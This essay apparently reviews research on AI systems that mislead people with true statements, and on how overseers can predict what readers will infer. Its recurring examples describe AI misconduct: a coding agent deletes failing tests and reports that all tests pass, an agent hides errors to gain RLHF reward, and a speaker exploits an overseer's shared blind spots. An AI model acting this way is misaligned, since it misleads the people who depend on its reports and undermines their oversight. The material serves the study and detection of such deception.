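A system can also mislead people without intending to, because its training may favor misleading outputs whether or not the system represents anyone's beliefs. In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a language model to describe a small heater. Half the descriptions say "Heats a room in ten minutes," which is true of a small room, and the other half add "up to 10 square meters." Shoppers buy the heater 8 percent of the time after reading the shorter description and 2 percent of the time after reading the longer one. The retailer repeatedly retrains the model so that it produces more of whatever sells. If $p_n$ is the share of short descriptions after $n$ rounds, and each kind grows in proportion to its sales, then

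$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1 - p_{n+1}} = \frac{0.08}{0.02} \times \frac{p_n}{1 - p_n}$$

The ratio of short descriptions to long ones rises from 1:1 to 64:1 in three rounds, so about 98 percent of the descriptions now leave out the limit on room size, though all of them are true. The model needs only a tendency to stop early to produce them, so neither a lie detector nor an intent detector would find anything. The shoppers' mistaken purchases selected for the short descriptions, much as birds select for stick insects that look like twigs.

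A more capable model might learn to predict what shoppers will believe, because that would help it sell heaters. There might then be intent for a detector to find. But the retailer would already have had a problem with misleading descriptions, and might never know whether its model was making such predictions.

Smith and colleagues discuss a real experiment with the same ambiguity. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, using rewards that favored applicants of certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but think further investigation would be needed to tell.

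Detectors for deliberate deception may also miss the unintended kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a probing method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. The method did no better than chance on models that had learned, through ordinary training on human approval, to better convince people that wrong answers were right. Those models may have had no intent to detect, or the method may just not have transferred to a new kind of case. Because their answers were wrong rather than misleadingly true, the result is more relevant to detecting intent than to detecting paltering.

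A speaker that intends to mislead already has a human model, meaning a representation of how people think, judge or behave. The poker player needs some idea of what a bet will suggest to an opponent, and the coding agent needs some idea of how the manager will interpret its report. Berger's proposed probe would work by reading that idea. Checking the speaker therefore still relies on a human model, but the model is in the system under inspection instead of the overseer, so the overseer has less control over how accurate it is and what the system uses it for. This matters to researchers who consider human models dangerous, because checking the speaker doesn't keep such models out of the AI systems involved.

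## How an overseer can predict what readers will infer

An overseer that doesn't rely on the speaker's idea of its audience has to predict for itself what readers will conclude. Researchers have found several ways to do this, mostly for other purposes, such as explaining how people understand each other or measuring the effects of news.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
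| Calculating an implicature | the situations and messages a reader has in mind, and how likely the reader thinks each situation is | the reader's probability for each situation after the message |
| Simulating a listener | a conversation and a list of the true facts | how far the listener's beliefs moved away from those facts |
| Planning around side effects | what a person can see and might want to do | how much an action would cost that person |
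| Testing readers and extrapolating | survey results for some texts, and ratings of many more | the expected effect of texts that nobody has tested |

### Calculating an implicature

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of Grice's account into a calculation. Their *Rational Speech Acts* model has three parts. A *literal listener* takes a message at face value and infers nothing beyond its literal content. A *speaker* prefers messages that would lead a literal listener to the truth. A *pragmatic listener* hears a message and works back to the situations in which such a speaker would probably have sent it. In symbols, the three are

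$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[u \text{ is true in } s]$$

$$S(u \mid s) \propto L_0(s \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

where $s$ is a situation and $u$ is a message. The bracket equals 1 if the message is true in that situation and 0 if it isn't, and $\propto$ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The number $\alpha$, or *speaker rationality*, sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative messages. (The full model can also give messages a cost, for instance because they are long, but here they are all free.) The last formula is Bayes' rule again. In the case of the deleted tests, the manager's likelihoods were a guess, whereas here they come from a theory of how speakers choose their words.

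Suppose that all the tests fail and the coding agent writes, "Some tests fail." The manager already knows that at least one test fails and thinks there is an even chance that all of them do. The only other message he thinks the agent could have sent is "All tests fail."

1. "Some tests fail" is true in both situations, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. "All tests fail" is true in only one, so the literal listener gives that one a probability of 1.
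2. If only some tests fail, the speaker has to say "some." If they all fail, both messages are true, with weights of 0.5 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the speaker therefore says "some" with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3$.
3. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and gives "not all" a probability of $1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75$.

At $\alpha = 4$ the first weight falls to $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. The speaker would say "some" only about 6 percent of the time when all the tests fail, so the pragmatic listener is about 94 percent confident that not all of them fail. The agent's true sentence has lowered the manager's probability that all the tests fail, which is the truth, from 0.5 to 0.25, or to 0.06 if he expects a more careful speaker. An overseer with the test log could run this calculation, compare the result with the log, and flag the sentence.

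The result depends on what the manager assumes:

| Assumption | Manager's probability for "not all" |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.75 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 0.94 |
| $\alpha = 1$, with a second round of reasoning | 0.83 |
| $\alpha = 1$, but he only asked whether any test fails | 0.67 |
| The agent writes "some" whatever happens | 0.50 |

The third row uses the version in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), where speaker and listener can reason about each other for any number of rounds. The fourth follows *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024), which takes from Roberts the point that the question under discussion determines whether people hear "some" as "not all." Both messages answer the question of whether any test fails, so a truthful speaker has no reason to prefer one and would say "some" half the time when all the tests fail. In the last row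 the manager, like the reviewer, has learned the agent's habits, and he learns nothing from the message.

The list of situations matters even more. Suppose the manager reads the agent's other report, "All tests in the suite pass," and realizes that the agent might have deleted the failing tests and could have said so. If he thinks this is as likely as working code, the arithmetic is the same as before and he becomes 75 percent confident that the code works. If deletion never occurs to him, he assumes that broken code would fail a test, so the report makes him certain that the code works. To predict his conclusion, an overseer has to know which possibilities he has considered, and the model can't supply them.

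Frank and Goodman avoided this problem by testing the model on games where people could see every possibility. In one, a speaker uses a single word to refer to one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Someone who hears "blue" should lean toward the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle." The model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 when $\alpha = 1$ and no object is favored beforehand.

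Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people in the United States online. 206 of them took the speaker's part, 276 placed bets that showed which objects people favored regardless of the speaker's word, and 263 took the listener's part and bet on which object the speaker meant. The researchers combined the second group's bets with the model's likelihoods to predict the third group's. In a set of slides, Goodman (2018) gives an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning the predictions accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the listeners' bets. The fit is excellent, but the game had only three objects and a few words.

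People who hear "warm" rarely infer "not hot," according to *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), while "some" reliably suggests "not all." The basic model doesn't capture this difference. Given equal priors, it predicts the same 0.75 for both inferences, because "hot" implies "warm" just as "all" implies "some." An overseer would need separate settings for different pairs of words, based on data about how people interpret them.

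*Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which builds a rival model from relevance theory, objects to the literal listener on principle. It argues that a speaker who plans for a hearer who understands only literal meanings would be naive, and would suit only a language that has no other kind of meaning. This objection matters less to an overseer than to a linguist, because the overseer needs to know what the manager concludes and can tolerate a wrong account of how he got there, as long as it doesn't lead to wrong predictions.

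### Simulating a listener

A language model can supply some of the possibilities that the calculation leaves out, because it was trained on a great deal of text about the inferences people draw. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to track a listener's beliefs during a conversation.

In one of their tasks, one model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house, and another plays the buyer. The house has five features, each either present or absent. The seller knows them all, and can tell the truth about a feature, lie about it or leave it out. The researchers don't tell the buyer to be suspicious. After the seller speaks, they ask a language model what the buyer now believes about each feature, given the conversation so far. If $\phi_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present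 and 0 when it is absent, and $b_i$ is the buyer's probability that it is present, *belief misalignment* over $n$ remarks by the seller is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{after}}| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{before}}|\right)$$

Suppose that the house isn't large, has no garage and is on a quiet street, and that the buyer starts at 0.5 on "large," "garage" and "quiet." In two remarks, the seller calls the house "quite spacious" and praises the street. The buyer moves to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. The total error rises from 1.5 to $0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7$, so the score is $(1.7 - 1.5)/2 = 0.1$.

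The seller never mentioned a garage, but the buyer inferred one from "spacious," and the measure counts that inference. However, the buyer's more accurate belief about the street offsets most of the harm. Collman pointed out this weakness with the remark about slippers. If the overseer knew how much each feature mattered to the buyer's decision, a developer could weight the features accordingly.

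The formal listener in the same paper is simpler than the simulated one. It believes that any feature the seller mentions is as described with probability $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. If this listener treats the features as unrelated, a true statement about one of them always brings its beliefs closer to the truth, so only lies can mislead it. An overseer that used this listener would again only be checking whether statements are true. Only the language model predicts implicatures, and the formulas don't show how well it does so.

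To find out whether the measure corresponds to anything people recognize, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness. They then calculated how closely each of five automated measures followed the ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
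| Share of remarks that a model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of remarks that are false | 0.609 |
| A model's rating of how deceptive each remark is | 0.584 |

With only 60 dialogues, a 95 percent confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the order of the top few is uncertain. More importantly, the raters were onlookers who judged how deceptive a conversation seemed, and nobody measured what they would have believed as buyers. The correlation is evidence that the simulated listener agrees with people about which conversations are deceptive, which is a weaker result than predicting what a real buyer would believe.

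Counting falsehoods and tracking beliefs ranked the four tasks very differently. Models told the fewest falsehoods when asking someone to donate to charity, but that task produced the highest belief misalignment, while a bargaining game had the most falsehoods and the lowest misalignment. If the simulated beliefs are roughly right, the researchers would have focused on the wrong task by checking only for falsehoods.

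Telling a model to be truthful didn't reliably reduce belief misalignment. On the house task, where misalignment scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, one large Llama model scored 0.67 by default and 0.75 when instructed to be truthful or cooperative. Training worked better. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a smaller Llama model for keeping misalignment low over whole conversations, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for its standard version. The trained model was also less successful on average at the seller's task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53, although both figures varied widely between conversations.

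The researchers scored the trained model with the measure they had trained it on. The model may have learned to leave buyers better informed, or it may partly have learned to say things that the simulated buyer doesn't read much into. Real buyers would have to read the conversations to settle this.

### Planning around what a person will believe

Both methods so far start with a message that someone has already written. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) instead considers a system that is still deciding what to do. An *epistemic side effect* is a change in somebody's knowledge or beliefs that is not part of the system's stated objective, such as a false belief, a loss of knowledge, or a true belief that does harm.

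In their example of the last kind, a man named Bob believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. In fact the mall is open, and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and gets infected. Like the customer who was afraid of aluminum, Bob combined a true statement with a false belief he already held.

The method applies to a robot that acts first and a person who acts afterward. The robot earns its usual reward $r$ at every step, and at the last step it also receives credit for how well the person will do. Leaving out a factor for discounting the future, which the researchers set to 1, that last reward is

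$$k_1\, r + k_2\, \mathbb{E}[V(o, s)]$$

where $o$ is everything the person has observed, $s$ is the actual state of the world, and $V(o, s)$ is how well the person can expect to do. The average is over the different goals and habits the person might have. What the person has seen determines what they do, and the true state determines how it turns out. A misleading report creates just this kind of gap, as when the manager releases a program because of what he has read and its customers get the code as it really is.

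Klassen and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterward. The person didn't watch the robot and can't see inside closed cupboards. The table shows what the person loses with each of three robots.

| What happens | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot allows for what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
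| Person needs dishes, and will search both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs utensils, and will search both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs dishes, and looks in only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet, and the robot's shortest path knocks over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard holds expired food, and the robot may leave it open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the wet-floor case, the robot loses 2 points by going around the sign and saves the person 10. With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 4.01$, the values in the experiment, the detour is easily worthwhile. The robot in the middle column doesn't take it because it assumes the person can see the water anyway. An overseer that knows about the deleted tests and assumes the manager does too would make the same mistake.

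The expired food example is the closest to a misleading truth. The person can see through the open cupboard door that there is food inside, which is true, but not that it has expired. They eat it and get sick. The third robot prevents this by closing the door.

These experiments only demonstrate the idea, because the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand. An earlier version of the work, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests that the robot could work out these behaviors itself. It would sample goals the person might have, learn how someone with each goal would act, and estimate how well that person would do. The robot would need to know what the person can observe, which is easier to determine in a kitchen than in a conversation.

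Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also penalizes lost reward and does not directly penalize false beliefs. A false belief that doesn't change what the person does therefore incurs no penalty, and the robot gains as much by hiding a fact as by explaining it. An assistant that followed this rule might keep Bob at home by letting him go on thinking the mall is closed, unless it also considered telling him about the infection risk. Klassen and colleagues say the method next needs an explicit model of people's beliefs, and suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model might provide it.

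### Testing readers and extrapolating

A more direct approach is to measure how texts affect people and then look for features of the texts that predict the effect. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this with headlines about COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 study in *Science*. They asked how much harm came from the false stories that fact-checkers flagged on Facebook and how much came from stories that nobody flagged.

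VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to get vaccinated, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered again. Seeing a piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between items, and an item didn't lower intentions just because it was false. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles.

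A separate group rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favored, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. When the researchers used both falsity and suggested harm as predictors, suggested harm was still significant and falsity wasn't, so a checker that assessed only truth would have missed the better predictor.

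The researchers then needed to predict the effects of 13,206 links that Facebook users had shared in the first three months of 2021, too many to test. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they extrapolated from the 130 tested headlines using crowd ratings and language-processing software. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it.

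When a post's effect on each viewer is multiplied by its reach, a mild headline can do more harm than a false post. Suppose a false post lowers vaccination intentions by 1.5 points and reaches one user in a hundred. It lowers the average across all users by 0.015 points. A headline that lowers intentions by only 0.3 points but reaches one user in five lowers the average by 0.06, four times as much. The real difference was larger. Flagged misinformation received 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that researchers estimated it lowered intentions by 0.05 points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. They estimated that the total effect was up to 3 million unvaccinated Americans.

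One *Chicago Tribune* headline accounted for a large share of this. In it, the paper reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating the cause. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined. The headline was accurate, and the paper acknowledged in the article that the cause of death was uncertain. But Walsh notes in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90 percent of people on social media read no further than the headline.

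The study measured intentions, though, and people's intentions can drop without their believing anything false. Someone who reads an accurate report of a rare side effect and reasonably decides to wait also counts toward the 2.28 points. To attribute the whole effect to false beliefs, the researchers would have had to ask people what they thought the risk was and compare their answers with the real risk. They also extrapolated from 130 headlines to a hundred times as many. The estimate leaves out photos, videos and text posts, so the researchers consider the total a lower bound.

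The study's design is probably more useful to an overseer than its numbers. An overseer can test a few hundred of an AI system's statements on real readers, find what predicts their effect, and then estimate the effect of the rest. This is like the consumer surveys that courts ask for, except that one round of testing covers many statements. It will miss any statement that affects readers in a way the tested ones didn't.

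### How accurate the predictions are

Three of the four methods can use a language model to list possibilities, report a listener's beliefs, or rate texts that no person has rated. The accuracy of these methods then depends on how well language models predict what people infer.

On familiar patterns they do about as well as people. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) tested models and people on the same items:

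| Kind of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar ("some" suggesting "not all") | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Discourse | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Conversational, invented for the test | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Conversational, from real use | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The gap is widest in the last row, which most resembles an overseer's job. Even people disagreed with the expected answer in that row 22 percent of the time, so a perfect score might not be the right goal. To predict what readers will conclude, an overseer should also predict their mistakes.

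The perfect scores in the first row don't by themselves show that the models used the speaker's sentence. As a control, the researchers removed that sentence from the items, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still correctly guessed what the speaker would believe on every scalar item. A model like that could correctly predict what readers will think after reading a report, but it might make the same prediction if the report said something else. An overseer should therefore ask for a prediction with and without the statement, for the same reason Wind wanted a control group for the Tums commercial.

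"Some" and "all" also make an easy test. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers who use only this pair may overestimate what models can do, because the strength of the inference varies so much between pairs of words. A model that has learned to strengthen every weak word would correctly infer "not all" from "some," but would also wrongly infer "not hot" from "warm."

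Models can also predict the direction of an inference correctly but misjudge its size. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) examined "even" and "only." "Even Sam solved it" suggests that Sam isn't very good at such problems, and "Only Sam solved it" suggests the opposite. People's ratings of ability averaged 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for sentences with "only," while the language model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The model's gap of 3.59 points was about 60 percent larger than people's gap of 2.24.

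An overseer with the same tendency would raise false alarms. The manager releases the program if he is more than 80 percent confident in it. If a report leaves him 75 percent confident but the overseer predicts 90, the overseer will flag a harmless report. Developers can correct for this by comparing the overseer's predictions with survey results and scaling the predictions down to match, if the exaggeration is about the same for all inferences. A model that exaggerates some inferences and misses others is harder to correct.

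Survey results also depend on how researchers ask. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (2026) used language models to propose interpretations for a Rational Speech Acts model, which is one way to get the model's list of possibilities. When people rated interpretations that other people had written, they mostly gave the literal and implied ones similar ratings. The paper's explanation is that a literal reading is still true, and raters may imagine a story in which it fits. In another experiment, people did prefer one interpretation. So an overseer trained on ratings of what a report *could* mean might miss what most readers take it to mean.

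### Whether models reason about the speaker

A model might predict readers well on published test items but badly elsewhere if it has learned facts about certain sentences instead of how to work out what people mean. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. It is odd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although both halves could be true. The speaker suggests that she believes it is raining by asserting it, then denies believing it.

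Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly open-weight, on 200 such sentences. Overall, the models ranked them as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. Context also affected their judgments. When a character named Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by an average of 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 53 with it.

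So far this looks like understanding. But in the Rational Speech Acts model, a listener's conclusions come from expectations about what a speaker would say. Zheng and colleagues checked whether this holds inside each model, in three steps:

1. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in, and asked the model how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation.
2. In separate prompts, they told the model that Robin had said one of the sentences, and asked how likely each situation was.
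3. They looked for situations that the model considered possible in step 2, although in step 1 it had treated the sentence as one that Robin wouldn't say there.

In one of these situations, inspections have shown Robin that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that she had said it, many of the same models inferred that she was in that situation.

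Within each family of models, such mismatches occurred in 2 to 34 percent of the situations where they could have. When the models reasoned step by step, the rate rose to between 27 and 58 percent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, which suggests that the rate rose because they recognized a famous puzzle and applied what they had read about it.

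These results compare each model with itself. People may be inconsistent in the same way, and a model could predict readers accurately without deriving its predictions from a theory of speakers. Zheng and colleagues also caution that larger commercial models may differ. Still, an overseer's hardest cases are new ones. Philosophers have written little or nothing about a coding agent that deletes its failing tests and reports to a manager who trusts it, so a model can't recite the answer. Given the rise in mismatches, developers also can't assume that an overseer will predict readers better if it reasons for longer.

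### The costliest errors

An overseer that always overestimates what readers will infer is a nuisance, but people will notice its false alarms. Errors that make it approve misleading statements are more serious because nobody notices them.

Predictions of what readers will infer can be wrong when the readers are unlike the people in the data. The participants in Frank and Goodman's study and in the vaccine experiments were all in the United States. A model fitted to them might do badly with readers elsewhere, or with readers who know much less about a subject than the people who write about it online. A newcomer to Biome who takes "Checked 236 files" to mean that there were no problems probably hasn't written much about it. A language model's training data includes far more text by people who know what the line means, so the model may predict that every reader will know it.

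An overseer that predicts only readers' average belief can also miss a misled minority. Suppose that after reading a report on broken code, 85 out of 100 managers are 30 percent confident that the code works, and the other 15 are 95 percent confident. The average is about 40 percent, well below the 80 percent at which a manager would release the code. An overseer that predicted this average perfectly would approve the report, and 15 managers would release broken code. A limit on the share of misled readers would catch this, but only if researchers who measure readers' beliefs publish the spread as well as the mean.

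In the vaccine study, the effect of misinformation didn't vary significantly with people's age, gender, party, vaccination status or earlier intentions, which is somewhat reassuring. But readers can differ in ways those categories don't capture, such as whether they know that this agent deletes tests.

The worst case is an overseer that shares the speaker's blind spots. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 misleading reports and checks whether each would mislead anyone before sending it. It recognizes 900 of them and rewrites those. Now suppose an overseer would also recognize 900 of the original 1,000. An overseer whose mistakes are independent of the agent's would catch about 90 of the 100 reports the agent missed, while one that makes the same mistakes would catch none. Testing them on a random sample of the original drafts wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would score about 90 percent.

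The agent in this example is trying to be honest, but one trying to mislead could use its self-check to find the 100 reports that the overseer will miss. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because many models learn from similar text, and EleutherAI's trivia experiment worked because models tend to have learned the same facts. Training a speaker against a simulated listener could make the problem worse, because the speaker would learn which implications the listener overlooks.

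Using a different model as the overseer should help if it makes different mistakes, but comparing two models can't reveal a mistake they both make. To find shared mistakes, developers need people who haven't seen the overseer's verdict. Developers could give a random sample of approved reports to readers like the intended ones and ask what those readers now believe. If 1 percent of approved reports were misleading, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. So 300 approved reports without a misled reader would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, at least for readers of that kind and until the speaker changes.

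## What scalable oversight assumes about the human judge

Developers already ask many people to read AI outputs, but they usually ask which output people prefer, not what the outputs led them to believe. They then train the AI system to produce more of what people preferred. If a true statement misled the people who judged it, this training will encourage more statements like it.

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Most proposals for it still rely on a judge at some point, so somebody has to notice when a true statement misleads that judge.

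### Three uses of a judge

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the AI system to score well on it. Suppose the manager compares two reports on the broken code, "All tests in the suite pass" and "I couldn't find the fault." He prefers the first because he thinks it describes working code. Nobody else is checking his interpretation, and he can't correct it unless he suspects it's wrong.

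In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The opponent could tell the manager about the deleted tests and has a reason to, since doing so would help it win.

In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets answers from AI assistants, and combines them. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions. Suppose the company supplied 200 tests and the coding agent deleted 12 of them. One assistant truthfully tells the manager that the company supplied 200 tests, and another that all tests in the suite pass. He concludes that the code passes 200 tests. Neither assistant saw the other's question, so only the manager could have noticed that the two answers don't support this conclusion. The next model is then trained to answer that the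 code passes all 200 tests, which is false.

Developers can also replace the human judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions methods in which an AI system gives the feedback, guided by a constitution or a specification. An AI judge that reads the agent's whole record knows about the deleted tests, so the report doesn't mislead it. But it has no reason to mark the report down unless developers instruct it to consider what the manager would conclude. It may therefore approve the same misleading statement that a human judge might reward after being misled.

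| Method | Who could notice, with a human judge | What changes with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | the judge | The judge may know more, but has to predict what people would conclude |
| Debate | the opponent | The opponent learns what sways an AI system, which may not be what misleads people |
| Amplification | the person combining the answers | The AI system may combine the answers correctly and not realize that a person wouldn't |

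### Rewarding what the judge believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the effects of RLHF when the judge sees only part of what happened and so rewards what they believe happened.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The judge sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the judge would take off 1 more point for a hidden failure.

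If the agent hides a failure, the log lists only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Suppose the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$, so the judge values this log at $-2$. A log that shows the failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. The judge therefore prefers the log without the error message, even while suspecting that the agent hid a failure.

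The table gives each strategy's average value in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50 percent of the time and the judge is 50 percent suspicious of a silent log. In the second, the installation succeeds 10 percent of the time and the judge is 90 percent suspicious.

| What the agent does | True value, first situation | Value to the judge | True value, second situation | Value to the judge |
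|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF selects whichever strategy the judge values most. In the first situation, it selects hiding errors even though showing them is better, and it would continue to do so unless the judge was more than 83 percent suspicious. In the second situation, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious judge would take the short log for a cover-up. The agent therefore makes another attempt that will probably fail, because the judge prefers a visible failure to a log that seems to hide one.

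Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. To define them, let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the judge expects after seeing the log. The judge's errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

where $E^+$ is how much the judge overestimates the agent's work and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Compared with the best strategy, an agent is guilty of deceptive inflation if it raises the average overestimate and looks better to the judge. It is guilty of overjustification if it lowers the average underestimate but does worse work. Hiding errors in the first situation raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. Trying CUDA in the second lowers the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0, at a cost of 3.5 points of real value.

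They also prove that whenever RLHF prefers a worse strategy to the best one, at least one of these problems is present. The proof is short. Averaging over everything that might happen,

$$\text{value to the judge} = \text{true value} + \overline{E^+} - \overline{E^-}$$

If a strategy has a lower true value than the best one but a higher value to the judge, then $\overline{E^+} - \overline{E^-}$ must be larger for that strategy than for the best one. Either its overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the developers have unlimited comparisons from the judge.

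An agent can also make its work look better than it is by doing nothing. In another example, the agent has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. If the judge is 90 percent sure that silence means success, an agent with an even chance of succeeding does best by not trying. It gets 4.5 points of undeserved credit, even though every line in the log is true. If the judge is only 10 percent sure, the agent tries to install NumPy with a long, detailed log that the judge would rather not read.

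A judge who knew the agent's strategy and reasoned perfectly would avoid both problems, because the judge's estimate of value would on average equal the true value. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that someone who knows an assistant's strategy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant blocks part of their view. But training changes the strategy. If the agent started hiding errors last week, a judge who relies on how it behaved last month will misread its logs, unless the judge knows how training is changing it.

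Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person can sometimes do best by withholding information, for instance if the person makes more mistakes when they have all of it. Withholding information therefore isn't always a sign of bad intentions, and an overseer that penalized every omission would discourage some helpful ones.

### An early experiment with real judges

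In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary feedback training would make a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programming model, they first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

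Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
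|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

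Much of the persuasion depended on falsehoods, such as invented statistics. But the question-answering model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and a judge who checked would have found them there. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program. A judge could truthfully have reported that all their tests passed, and this would have misled both the judge and anyone who read the report.

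When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. So the misleading was apparently caused by what the reward measured, not by reinforcement learning in general. The exact figures may not apply to current models, which are far more capable, or to judges with more time and better tools.

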